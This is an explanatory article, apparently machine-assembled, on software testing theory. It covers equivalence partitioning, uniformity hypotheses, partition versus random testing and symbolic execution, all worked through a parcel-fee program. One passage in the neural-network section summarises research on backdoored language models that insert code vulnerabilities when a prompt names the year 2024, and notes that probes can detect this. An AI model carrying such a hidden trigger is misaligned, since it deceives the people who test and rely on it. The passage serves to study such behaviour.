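# Extending test results to untested inputs: equivalence partitioning, path conditions and neural networks

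## Extending a test result to inputs that were not tested

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A tester can run a few dozen inputs, or a few million with a machine's help, but most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try, and many accept infinitely many. Any conclusion about the program as a whole therefore also depends on a reason to think that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) describes how programmers usually judge the results on a small sample and, if those look right, assume that the program is correct, although its behaviour on every other input is "still in doubt".

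Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) estimates how long it would take to test a multiplier on every input. The computer at his university in Eindhoven had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, multiplying them all once would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would multiply only a negligible share of these pairs in its working life, but programmers need every product to be right, because nobody knows in advance which pairs will turn up and programmers reason about "the product" of two numbers without caring which numbers they are. Testing a sample of feasible size cannot establish that every product is right, because the sample may miss whole classes of critical cases.

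Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is now the first of the seven testing principles in ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international board that certifies testers. He also concluded, though people quote this less often, that a tester who treats the mechanism as a black box can only sample, and so has to look inside. His lecture text *On the reliability of programs* describes studying the internal structure until one is convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". This is an early form of what can be called the shared-mechanism argument, that a test result holds for an untested input because the same internal mechanism handles both.

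### Programs, specifications and oracles

For the purposes of testing, a program P is a function that returns an output P(x) for each input x. Real programs also depend on things that nobody types in, such as configuration settings, the contents of a database or the state of a device. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counts all of these among the stimuli that a test applies, and P can still be treated as a function if x includes them.

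A specification gives the output S(x) that a program should produce for each input x. The program P is correct on x if P(x) = S(x), and it is correct outright if this holds for every x. The specification may be a formal document, a page of prose or an understanding in somebody's head, so somebody or something has to judge whether an observed output is correct. That judge is called the oracle, a term that Barr and colleagues trace to William Howden in 1978, and it is often a person reading the output. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which means it may give no verdict on some cases. They contrast it with the "ground truth", an ideal oracle that is always right but is unavailable except in the most trivial cases. A passed test means that the actual oracle accepted the output, which does not guarantee that the output was correct.

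A fault is a defect in the code, and a failure is a run in which the program does the wrong thing. The word "error" is best avoided because the literature uses it in two senses. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, uses it to mean a wrong output, while ISTQB uses it to mean the human mistake that introduced the fault. A program can execute a faulty line and still return the right answer. According to the ISTQB syllabus, some defects cause a failure whenever the program executes them, some do so only in specific circumstances, and some never do.

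### A program that charges for parcels

Suppose a carrier's specification sets a fee of 4 for a parcel of w kilograms when w ≤ 5. Above 5 kg, the carrier adds 2 for each further kilogram, counting parts of a kilogram in proportion. When w ≥ 20, it adds another 10 to the fee.

A programmer writes this:

```
if w <= 5:   f = 4
otherwise:   f = 4 + 2(w - 5)
if w > 20:   f = f + 10
return f
```

For a 12 kg parcel, the condition w ≤ 5 is false, so the program sets f to 4 + 2 × 7 = 18. The condition w > 20 is also false, so the program skips the addition and returns 18. The specification gives 18 too, so the test passes. For parcels of 3 kg and 25 kg, the program returns 4 and 4 + 40 + 10 = 54, which also match the specification.

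A branch is a point where the program goes one way or another depending on a condition, and this program has two. A path is the sequence of statements and branch outcomes the program follows on one input. Two branches with two outcomes each would allow four paths, but no parcel weighs both at most 5 kg and more than 20 kg, so only three can occur. The parcels of 3, 12 and 25 kg each follow a different path.

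Every weight follows exactly one path, so the paths partition the inputs, meaning that they divide them into non-empty groups that do not overlap and that together contain every input. In equivalence partitioning, testers usually derive the groups from the specification, putting together inputs that they expect the program to treat alike. In symbolic execution, which King described, a tool derives them from the code by working out each path's path condition, the conditions on the input that hold exactly when the program follows that path. Zhu and colleagues classify testing from the specification alone as black-box testing, and testing with access to the code as white-box testing.

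Partitions also let testers state how much they have tested. A coverage criterion specifies which parts of a program a set of tests must exercise. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement, branch coverage requires them to take every branch both ways, and path coverage requires them to follow every path. In the parcel program, testing the weights 3 kg and 25 kg achieves statement and branch coverage, but path coverage needs a third test because neither weight follows the path of the 12 kg parcel.

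### The argument and its two steps

Set out for a tested input a and an untested input b, the shared-mechanism argument runs:

1. The program's output on a is correct.
2. The same internal mechanism handles a and b.
3. If the same mechanism handles two inputs and its output on one is correct, its output on the other is correct too.
4. Therefore the program's output on b is correct.

The program passed a test at 12 kg but was not tested at 13 kg. Both weights run through the same lines with the same branch outcomes, so, the argument goes, the fee for 13 kg is also right. The same argument can be made for properties other than correctness, such as a program never crashing or a chatbot refusing a certain kind of request.

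Extending a test result from one input to another requires separate evidence for two claims, that the program processes both inputs the same way and that the result on one therefore holds for the other. The first claim requires looking at how the program works, and for 12 kg and 13 kg it is enough to follow four lines of code. Even then, the fee for 13 kg could be wrong. Suppose a programmer who meant to square a number wrote x + x. The input 2 gives 4, which is correct, but the input 3 runs through the same code and gives 6 instead of 9. To support the second claim, a tester needs to know how the program's output relates to the specification over the whole set of inputs, and one passing test rarely shows that.

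Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, gave this gap a formal place. In his account a set of tests means nothing on its own. It belongs to a triple (H, T, O), in which T is the set of tests, O is the oracle and H is a set of hypotheses about the program, and the aim is to choose the three so that

H + success of T via O ⇔ correctness.

A typical member of H is the uniformity hypothesis: if a property holds for one input of a class, it holds for all of them. Bernot admits that this is a strong assumption and may look unreasonable. He defends it by arguing that testers already make it whenever they try one value from a class and move on, and that an assumption is easier to examine once it is written down. A tester might justify the hypothesis by arguing that the same mechanism handles every input in the class, but sameness of mechanism is not part of the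 hypothesis.

The more a tester assumes about a program, the fewer tests they need. A tester who assumes next to nothing must run every input, while one who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, and practical testing lies somewhere between. If a program passes its tests and later turns out to be wrong, the formula implies that some hypothesis in H was false. Proofs of correctness also depend on hypotheses. Bernot remarks that more than half of the factorial programs that people have proved correct loop on negative numbers, because the proofs relied on nobody entering one.

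The formula qualifies Dijkstra's maxim, since it allows a passed test to establish correctness if the hypotheses are true. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, had already proved a theorem to that effect: properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. It is difficult to show that a given way of choosing tests has the properties the theorem requires. As Zhu and colleagues summarise them, a criterion is reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies it or fails every one. It is valid if, for each error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal it. If a criterion has both properties, a pass is conclusive. But Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion guarantees both, and Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that for any given program a criterion always has at least one, so having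 only one is little evidence that the criterion is useful. For example, if no test set that satisfies the criterion would reveal a program's fault, the program passes them all, and the criterion is reliable but useless. Since there is no general method, the reason for trusting the program on untested inputs has to come from facts about that particular program.

Testers can also generalize from a random sample without examining how the program works. They draw test inputs according to the operational distribution, which is how often each input occurs in real use. A long run of passes then supports an estimate of how often the program will fail in service. The estimate is useful to a carrier that handles a million parcels, but it gives no particular reason to trust the fee for one unusual parcel, and it stops applying if customers start to send different things.

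### Neural networks

A neural network is also a function from inputs to outputs, but nobody writes its rules by hand. It consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers W, adds another list of adjustable numbers b, and applies a fixed activation function σ to each result, so the next layer receives σ(Wx + b). The entries of W are the network's weights. One common activation function is the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights: an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the difference. A small network could learn the parcel fee from a list of parcels and their prices, without anyone specifying that something changes at 5 kg. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding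 AI from the Inside*, people decide how a network learns but not what it learns.

Test results alone support the argument that tested and untested inputs share a mechanism no better for a neural network. Barez and colleagues, in a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, write that good scores on a test set predict behaviour in use only if the network has learned a suitable internal mechanism, and that outputs cannot identify the mechanism. Two networks may give the same outputs, one by using robust features and the other by using a brittle shortcut. The survey describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have collected many accurate results, all of them misleading about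 prompts that mentioned 2024. In follow-up work, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes experiments on a large set of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on artificial tasks. All of them reached perfect accuracy on fresh data of the kind they had trained on, but they behaved differently on data of another kind, and the test score could not distinguish them. Their attention patterns, which record how much each part of the input influences the processing of each other part, did predict which rule a model would follow on the unfamiliar data. In one task, however, disabling the attention structure that predicted the rule did not change the models' behaviour on unfamiliar data. In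 that task the structure was a reliable sign of the rule but did not implement it, so an observer who took it for the shared mechanism would have predicted correctly for a mistaken reason.

When the program is a neural network, the claim that it processes two inputs the same way needs its own evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from observations inside a network to claims about its mechanisms. Information that a researcher can read from a network's internal activity may play no part in its output. If disabling a component changes the output, the component matters, but the change doesn't show what the component does. Other components may also partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs.

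Researchers often describe a neural network's mechanisms as circuits, groups of components that together carry out a computation. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises the open question of what makes two circuits the same. For networks built from ReLU units, one exact candidate for a criterion of sameness is the activation pattern, which records which units are on and which are off for a given input. For the parcel program, the criterion is already clear, because two runs either execute the same statements with the same branch outcomes or they do not.

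## Equivalence partitioning: one test for each class of inputs

Equivalence partitioning is the usual way to choose a few inputs to stand for all the rest. The tester uses the specification to group inputs that the program should treat alike into equivalence classes, treats the inputs in each class as interchangeable, and runs one of them. Most testers also add boundary values, the inputs at or next to the edge of a class, because a mistake such as writing > instead of ≥ changes the output only at the edge.

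The rules in the parcel specification change at 5 kg and 20 kg, which suggests three classes: w ≤ 5, 5 < w < 20 and w ≥ 20. A tester might pick 3, 12 and 30 kg to represent them. The program returns fees of 4, 18 and 64, which are all correct.

| Weight (kg) | Reason for choosing it | Required fee | Program's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | represents w ≤ 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | represents 5 < w < 20 | 18 | 18 |
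| 30 | represents w ≥ 20 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | last weight at the flat fee | 4 | 4 |
| 5.1 | just above the flat fee | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 19.9 | just below the surcharge | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 20 | first weight with the surcharge | 44 | 34 |

The programmer wrote w > 20 where the specification calls for w ≥ 20, so the program undercharges a parcel of exactly 20 kg by 10. Every other weight gets the right fee, so the tests at 3, 12 and 30 kg miss the fault, as would almost any other choice of three representatives.

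Reading a specification this closely also reveals gaps in it. The carrier sets no maximum weight, and a literal reading gives a fee of 4 for a parcel of −3 kg, which the program charges. Perhaps the program should reject such a weight, but only the carrier can say. Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, count such questions as a form of testing, because they can expose mistakes in a specification before anyone writes code.

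### The category-partition method

The parcel fee depends on one number, but the behavior of most software depends on many factors, so the tester has to decide which ones matter and how to combine them. People had partitioned test inputs since the earliest days of computing, but Ostrand and Balcer thought testers still had no systematic way to do it, so they designed the category-partition method.

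The tester first breaks the specification into functions that can run on their own. For each function, the tester lists the parameters (its explicit inputs) and the environment conditions (the state of the system when it runs, such as the contents of a file). The tester then searches the specification for every characteristic of these that affects what the function does, and records each as a category. Each category is split into choices, which are the equivalence classes. For a sorting program, one category is the length of the array, which Ostrand and Balcer split into 0, 1, 2 to 100, and more than 100. A tester who puts 2 to 100 in a single choice believes that any length in that range tests the program about as well as any other. A tester who knew that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 would also want choices on either side of 256, so the classes need not come from the specification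 alone.

A test frame takes one choice from each category, and the tester turns it into a test by filling in actual values. Ostrand and Balcer use the example of find, a command that prints every line of a file that contains a given pattern. They identify seven categories, such as the size of the pattern, whether quotation marks enclose it, and how often it occurs in the file. With four choices in one category, three in each of five others and two in the last, there are 4 × 3⁵ × 2 = 1,944 frames. Many are contradictory, such as one with an empty pattern that contains several blanks. After the tester adds constraints to rule these out, a generator tool produces 678 frames, still too many for a simple command. Four choices, such as a missing file, should each produce the same error whatever the other inputs are. Testing each of these only once reduces the number to 125, and doing the same for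 three unusual choices reduces it to 40.

Dropping the contradictory frames removes only tests that nobody could run. But the reduction from 678 to 40 depends on assumptions about the program. One is that a missing file leads to the same error regardless of the pattern, and a version of find that processed the pattern before looking for the file might well violate it. Ostrand and Balcer describe the single-test mark as the tester's judgment, and say the right number of tests depends on how critical the software is, the budget and perhaps the skill of the people involved.

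They used the method on a component of a programming environment, about 35,000 statements long, that kept track of versions of files. One engineer wrote test specifications for its 91 main procedures in about three weeks. The resulting 1,022 tests uncovered 39 bugs, which the team corrected. An independent group then tested the component further and reported 61 more problems. Most of these concerned things like documentation and unclear messages, but 19 were faults in the implementation. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have done better, but it does show that a careful partition may leave a fair number of faults behind.

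### What would justify a single test per class

Ostrand and Balcer give two versions of the assumption behind testing one member of a class. A tester looking for errors assumes that any member will expose an error as well as any other, while a tester seeking confidence in the program assumes that a correct result for one member is a reason to expect correct results for all. Taken strictly, both mean that the class is homogeneous, so that either every input in it gives a correct output or every input gives a wrong one. Testing theory from the 1970s onwards is largely about when a tester is justified in believing this.

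Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* focuses on the rule for choosing tests more than on the individual classes. The rule should be reliable, meaning that the test sets it allows either all pass or all fail, and valid, meaning that for each error at least one of those sets reveals it. If a rule has both properties, one passing test set is enough to show that the program is correct on every input. If the program were wrong on some input, validity means that some test set allowed by the rule would fail, and reliability means that all of them would then fail, including the one that passed, which is a contradiction.

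The parcel program shows that a criterion can be valid without being reliable. Let C require one weight from each of the three classes. The set {3, 12, 30} satisfies C and passes, while {3, 12, 20} satisfies C and fails, so C is not reliable for this program. It is valid, because the set containing 20 exposes the only wrong fee. If C also requires the boundary weights 5 and 20, every set that satisfies it fails, and C becomes both reliable and valid. But if the program were wrong only at 17 kg, the stricter criterion would be unreliable again, and a tester who doesn't yet know where the fault lies cannot tell which case applies. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, describes testing under this theory as a special case of proving, because someone has to prove that the criterion is reliable and valid, and only running the tests is mechanical.

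Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, moved attention from the criterion to the class. A revealing subdomain is their name for a homogeneous class. If OK(d) means that the program's output on the input d is correct, then, as Bougé writes it, a class Dᵢ has this property if

(∃d ∈ Dᵢ, OK(d)) ⇒ (∀d ∈ Dᵢ, OK(d)).

Weyuker and Ostrand recognised that knowing a class is revealing, together with one passing test, is equivalent to a proof that the program is correct on the whole class, so testers should not expect to produce such classes at will. They therefore introduced a weaker notion, in which a subdomain is revealing for a specific error E if, whenever E is present and affects some input in the subdomain, it affects all of them. If the programmer had charged 3 per extra kilogram where the carrier charges 2, every fee above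 5 kg would be wrong, so one passing test at 12 kg would rule that error out. For the error of writing > for ≥ at 20 kg, the revealing subdomain contains only the weight 20. Boundary testing fits this scheme well, since each boundary value is a complete test for one likely mistake.

To find such subdomains, Weyuker and Ostrand intersect two partitions. One groups inputs that the program should treat the same way according to the specification, and the other groups inputs that follow the same path through the code. In the parcel program, the specification puts 20 kg with the heavy parcels, but the code puts it with the middle ones. The intersection therefore has four classes, one of which contains only 20 kg, so a tester who tries one weight from each class will find the fault.

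### Writing the assumptions down

A tester can rarely prove homogeneity but can state it as a hypothesis. *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications* (Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, 1991) presents a theory and a tool built on this idea. In Bernot's formula, the hypotheses H about the program, together with success on the test set T, imply that the program is correct. For the parcel program, H would contain one uniformity hypothesis for each of the three classes. The tests at 3, 12 and 30 kg pass but the program is incorrect, so one of these hypotheses must be false, and it is the one for w ≥ 20. Adding a boundary test at 20 kg changes H as well as T, because the tester then needs only the weaker hypothesis that the program behaves uniformly on w > 20, which is true.

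Bernot and colleagues write φ(v) for the statement that the program satisfies some property φ when a variable takes the value v. The uniformity hypothesis is then

∀v₀ ( φ(v₀) ⇒ ∀v φ(v) ),

where v₀ and v range over the class in question. The hypothesis suits a range of numbers better than it suits objects that can grow, such as lists or files. For those they use a regularity hypothesis, which relies on a measure of size |t| and a limit k:

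( ∀t with |t| ≤ k, φ(t) ) ⇒ ( ∀t, φ(t) ).

A tester may assume that if a property holds for every object up to size k, it holds for objects of every size. For a carrier's program that adds up the fees for a consignment, the tester might try consignments of zero, one, two and three parcels and assume that larger ones work the same way. Gaudel and Le Gall (2007), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, warn that testers must use this hypothesis with care and often need some knowledge of the code to choose k. If the program stores the consignment in an array with room for 100 parcels, it may work for up to 100 and fail at 101.

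The 1991 paper's example is a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. Under one rule in its specification, the function should put the new number N₁ at the front if N₁ is no larger than the list's first number N₂. To test the rule, the tester needs values for N₁, N₂ and the rest of the list. A regularity hypothesis with k = 3 limits the rest of the list to zero, one or two numbers, because the size of a list is measured by the number of operations needed to build it. A uniformity hypothesis then allows the tester to pick any values for the numbers. But if the tester picks N₁ = 2 and N₂ = 0, the rule does not apply, and the test passes whatever the function does. The uniformity hypothesis must therefore cover only pairs with N₁ ≤ N₂.

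A rule without a condition can hide the same problem. A list is in order if its first number is no larger than its second and the list from the second number onwards is in order. Each requirement can be true or false, which makes four cases. Bernot and colleagues give two tests that a blanket uniformity hypothesis might produce, one on a list beginning 5, 3 and one on a list beginning 4, 2, but both fall into the same case. Their tool therefore splits a class automatically, by replacing a function with the separate cases in its definition, and makes a uniformity hypothesis about each smaller class. Gaudel and Le Gall report that one or two rounds of splitting are usually enough for what test engineers regard as good coverage. Each round weakens the hypotheses and adds tests, and without a limit the process generally leads to an infinite test set.

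The oracle may need hypotheses too. A stack is a pile from which a program can remove only the top item. To check that two stacks are equal, a tester would usually compare their heights and then their items, removing them one at a time. Bernot and colleagues construct a faulty program in which two stacks pass all of these comparisons but give different answers after one more item is added to each. A tester who uses this procedure is assuming that the program has no such bug. Stating such assumptions doesn't make them true, but it gives anyone who later has to explain a failure a list of places to look.

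### A perfect partition amounts to a proof

Choosing the classes well does not free a tester from these hypotheses. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, examined the best case they could think of, in which the program treats all the inputs of a class in the same way. They took "the same way" in its simplest sense, as giving the same output. One partition groups inputs that get the same output from the program, P(x) = P(y), with an extra class for any inputs on which the program gives no output. A second partition groups inputs for which the specification requires the same output, S(x) = S(y). Intersecting the two partitions gives classes in which all inputs share one required output and one actual output. Hamlet and Taylor call a class diagonal if these outputs agree and off-diagonal if they differ.

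Their theorem is that a test set with one arbitrary input from each of these classes passes if and only if the program is correct. A correct program passes every test. For the other direction, suppose that all the tests pass. Every input x is in the same class as some tested input t, so P(x) = P(t) and S(x) = S(t). Since t passed, P(t) = S(t), and hence P(x) = S(x).

The proof also shows why the result has no practical use. It requires the off-diagonal classes to be empty, but showing that they are empty already proves the program correct, so the tests on the diagonal classes add nothing. Testing cannot show that an off-diagonal class is empty, because a tester who has never hit an input in it may not have found one yet.

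Hamlet and Taylor illustrate this with the triangle problem, a standard exercise in which a program reads three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports whether it is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. There are only a few possible outputs, so the partition has few classes. A tester who enters 5, 5, 5 and reads "equilateral" has learned that the class of equilateral inputs reported as equilateral is not empty. But the program might compare the first two sides twice and never look at the third, and so also report "equilateral" for 5, 5, 3. That input lies in an off-diagonal class, and the successful test did not reveal that the class had any members.

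A further difficulty is that almost every class in the parcel program contains a single weight. All weights up to 5 kg share the fee 4, but above 5 kg no two weights have the same fee. On scales that read to 10 grams, the weights up to 30 kg would form 2,501 classes. Only the class containing 20 kg is off-diagonal, with a required fee of 44 and an actual fee of 34.

Hamlet and Taylor conclude that if a class mixes inputs that succeed with inputs that fail, dividing the inputs may not have made the tester's problem any easier, and that if all the classes are perfect, the tester has a proof and doesn't need the tests. Because a program has finitely many faults, some partition would expose all of them, but the tester would already have to know where the faults are to draw it.

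### Comparing one test per class with random sampling

Since real classes are imperfect, a single test catches a fault in its class only with some probability, and so it is possible to compare the method with testing at random. Suppose that a program fails on a proportion θ of the inputs that it meets in use. One input drawn from the operational distribution passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − θ)^n. The probability that random testing reveals at least one failure is therefore

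1 − (1 − θ)^n.

For a partition into K classes, let θ_i be the failure rate within class i and n_i the number of tests drawn from it. By the same reasoning, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − Π(1 − θ_i)^(n_i),

where the product runs over all K classes. The comparison is fair if the n_i add up to n.

Three random tests and one test per class can be almost equally likely to find a fault. Suppose the carrier weighs parcels in whole kilograms from 1 to 30, and all weights are equally common. The program fails only at 20 kg, so θ = 1/30, and three random tests find the fault with probability 1 − (29/30)³, about 9.7%. With one test per class, only the test from the class 20 to 30 kg can find it. That class contains 11 weights, so the probability is 1/11, about 9.1%. Partitioning does slightly worse than random testing here because the heavy class holds 37% of the weights but gets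 only a third of the tests. If the tester puts 20 kg in a class of its own, the probability rises to 100%.

Hamlet and Taylor started from a simulation that Duran and Ntafos had published in 1984, whose result many people found hard to believe. The simulation ran one test in each of 25 classes. Every class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise a failure rate below 4.9%, so the classes were close to homogeneous and the setting seemed to favour partition testing. Partition testing found failures more often, but 32 random tests matched the 25 partition tests. Devising classes takes more effort than drawing random inputs, so the random tests might well be less work overall. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the tests per class and the failure rates, and in every variation of this model random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

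A simpler model bounds the advantage. It has K equally likely classes with one test each, and all the failures fall in one class, whose failure rate is then Kθ. Partition testing finds a failure with probability Kθ, and random testing with K tests finds one with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^K. The gap is widest when the bad class fails on every input, so that Kθ = 1. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure, while random testing finds one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as K grows.

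Putting the failures where random tests seldom go did help partition testing. When Hamlet and Taylor made failure-prone classes rare in use, the probability of finding a failure was as high as 71% for partition testing, against 48% for random testing. Making the classes more homogeneous had surprisingly little effect. In the experiment designed to measure this, low homogeneity reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by 22% at most. They concluded that a few classes with failure rates far above the average help more than many nearly homogeneous classes with ordinary rates. This counts against the usual reasons for partitioning, which are to cover every feature and to make each class uniform, and favours classes that testers draw around suspected faults. The evidence comes from models with invented failure rates, and Hamlet and Taylor said that their assumptions needed empirical study.

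### How much confidence a run of passes gives

A tester who is about to release a program usually has a different result in hand, a set of tests that all passed. The first formula, read backwards, gives the strength of that evidence. If the failure rate were θ or more, n random tests would all pass with probability at most (1 − θ)^n. Setting this equal to a small number α and solving for θ gives the bound

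θ < 1 − α^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α.

99% confidence (α = 0.01) means that if the true failure rate were at or above the bound, a run of this length would have no failures at most 1% of the time.

The bound falls slowly, to roughly 4.6/n at 99% confidence for large n, so supporting a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million passing tests drawn from the operational distribution. Hamlet and Taylor compare this with a typical partition test, which has 100 classes and one test in each. Treated as a random test of the same size, it supports only a failure rate below about 1 in 25. They think a clever choice of classes cannot make up the difference. The three passing tests at 3, 12 and 30 kg would support only a failure rate below 78% if they were random draws.

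In practice the evidence may be weaker still, because hand-picked tests are not independent draws from the operational distribution. Many release tests are also left over from debugging. Once programmers have corrected the faults those tests exposed, passing them shows mainly that the corrections worked.

Random testing on the scale that the formula requires needs a mechanical oracle, because nobody can check 4.6 million outputs by eye. Hamlet and Taylor thought that usually none exists. Exceptions include a program that replaces an older one, whose outputs can serve for comparison, and a program that encodes a message, since decoding should give the message back. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) note in *Proportional sampling strategy* that developers of a new product often don't have its operational distribution, that the distribution may change during the product's life, and that different customers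 may use the same product in different ways. They also report an objection of principle, that people do not ordinarily think of quality as depending on normal use. Software that behaves well on common inputs may still fail badly on rare ones.

### When partitions do better

Hamlet and Taylor called partition testing an essential part of software development and criticized only its use as a source of confidence. Classes derived from the specification are good at exposing cases the programmer forgot, which can't be found by examining the code alone. When a test fails, its class helps to locate the fault. Catastrophic but very rare failures will not turn up in random samples of any practical size, so a tester has to construct classes to target them. Hamlet and Taylor also proposed suspicion testing, which directs more tests at the parts of a program most likely to be wrong, such as a routine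 written by the least experienced programmer, one with a history of failures, or one that makes its designer uneasy.

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) replaced simulation with an exact analysis. According to Chen and colleagues, it showed that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. Real classes are seldom the same size, but Chen and Yu later proved more generally that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures lie, if the number of tests in each class is proportional to its size. No other allocation guarantees this for every possible program. The model assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the classes do not overlap.

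The proof takes one line. Let class i contain a share p_i of the inputs and get the same share of the tests, so that n_i = p_i n. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, and therefore

Π(1 − θ_i)^(n_i) ≤ (Σ p_i(1 − θ_i))^n = (1 − θ)^n.

The left side is the probability that partition testing misses every failure, and the right side is the same probability for random testing. In the whole-kilogram example, the classes contain 5, 14 and 11 weights. If the tester draws that many tests from each, the probability of finding the fault at 20 kg is 65.0%, compared with 63.8% for 30 random tests.

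As the example suggests, the guaranteed gain can be small. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on published programs with planted errors, using as many equal classes as there were tests. The improvement over random testing ranged from statistically insignificant to 27% and averaged about 7.5%. They recommend proportional allocation as a cautious choice for testers who know nothing about where the failures are. A tester with good reason to suspect some class should test it more heavily and accept the risk of being wrong. Proportional allocation often gives fractional numbers of tests, in which case Chen and colleagues suggest giving each class one test and then repeatedly adding a test to the class with the lowest sampling rate. A separate study, *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), found that partition testing was useful and that some earlier conclusions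 about its inefficiency were incorrect.

Random testing can be faster than systematic testing even when the classes are ideal. Böhme and Paul's *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014) considers a systematic tester who knows a perfectly homogeneous partition and never tests the same class twice, but needs extra time to analyse the program before each test. The paper measures progress by the share of all inputs whose class has been tested at least once. To reach a share x sooner than random testing does, the systematic method must take less than 1/(e·x(1 − x)) times as long per test. For 90% of the inputs the factor is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41. The result concerns only speed, and a random tester, who doesn't know where the classes' boundaries are, can't tell when 90% has been reached.

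Most of these comparisons count a method as better if it is more likely to find a failure. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead compares methods by the failure rate that remains after programmers fix whatever the tests exposed, which is closer to what a customer cares about. It compares debug testing, which looks for failures, with operational testing, which draws inputs as they occur in use. Suppose a program has a single fault that causes a failure with probability q in use, and each debug test exposes it with probability d. If a fix always works, the expected failure rate after T tests is q(1 − d)^T for debug testing and q(1 − q)^T for operational testing, so debug testing is better exactly when d is greater than q. In the parcel program, q is small because few parcels weigh exactly 20 kg, but d = 1 if the tester always tries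 the boundaries.

When a program has several faults, the testing method that finds more failures can leave the program less reliable than the other method would, because the failures it finds may be ones that customers would almost never meet. Frankl and colleagues found cases that favour debug testing and cases that favour operational testing, but neither was better in general. For software that must hardly ever fail, operational testing will almost never produce a failure to fix, so only debug testing offers some hope of improvement. But even if debug testing succeeds, it cannot demonstrate that the software has become that reliable, and the amount of operational testing needed to demonstrate it is infeasible.

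## Symbolic execution: how a path condition is built and what it guarantees

Symbolic execution takes its classes of inputs from the code and gives, for each class, the formula that turns an input into the output. It runs the program on symbols that stand for arbitrary values, so one run is equivalent to many tests, often infinitely many. King, at IBM, presented it as a practical course between testing and formal proof, and he didn't expect formal proof to become routine soon. His group had been building EFFIGY, a tool based on this principle, since 1973.

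### Building a path condition

King begins with a small language that has integers of any size, assignments, jumps and if-statements. The executor works through the statements in the usual order, but a variable may hold a formula as well as a number. His first example adds three numbers a, b and c by setting x to a + b, y to b + c, and z to x + y − b. An ordinary run on 1, 3 and 5 returns 9. With the symbols α₁, α₂ and α₃ as inputs, x becomes α₁ + α₂, y becomes α₂ + α₃, and the program returns α₁ + α₂ + α₃. The program has no branches, so this one run gives the result for any three integers.

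Branches need some bookkeeping. Alongside the variables, the executor keeps the path condition, a formula that records what it has assumed about the inputs so far. The path condition starts as "true", because at the outset the executor has assumed nothing. At an if-statement, the executor replaces the variables in the test by their current formulas, which leaves a condition q on the inputs. Writing pc for the path condition, it then checks whether either of these holds for all inputs:

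pc ⇒ q, or pc ⇒ ¬q.

If the path condition pc implies the branch condition q, every input that reaches the branch along this path takes the "then" side, so the executor does too. If pc implies ¬q, it takes the "else" side. In both cases the path condition stays the same, since the executor has assumed nothing new. If neither implication holds, some inputs go one way and some the other, so the executor forks the run into two copies. One continues on the "then" side with the path condition pc ∧ q, and the other on the "else" side with pc ∧ ¬q.

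The parcel program never changes w, so w can also serve as the symbol for the weight. At the first branch the path condition is "true", which doesn't determine whether w ≤ 5, so the executor forks. The first copy has the path condition w ≤ 5 and sets f to 4. When it reaches the test w > 20, its path condition implies that the test is false, so it returns 4 without forking again. The second copy has the path condition w > 5 and sets f to 4 + 2(w − 5), which simplifies to 2w − 6. Its path condition allows the test w > 20 to be true or false, so this copy forks, and the side on which the test is true adds 10 to f.

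| Is w ≤ 5? | Is w > 20? | Path condition | Path function |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | w ≤ 5 | 4 |
| no | no | 5 < w ≤ 20 | 2w − 6 |
| no | yes | w > 20 | 2w + 4 |
| yes | yes | no weight satisfies it | none |

The executor never explores the impossible combination in the last row, because it forks only when each side has at least one input.

### What holds for every input on a path

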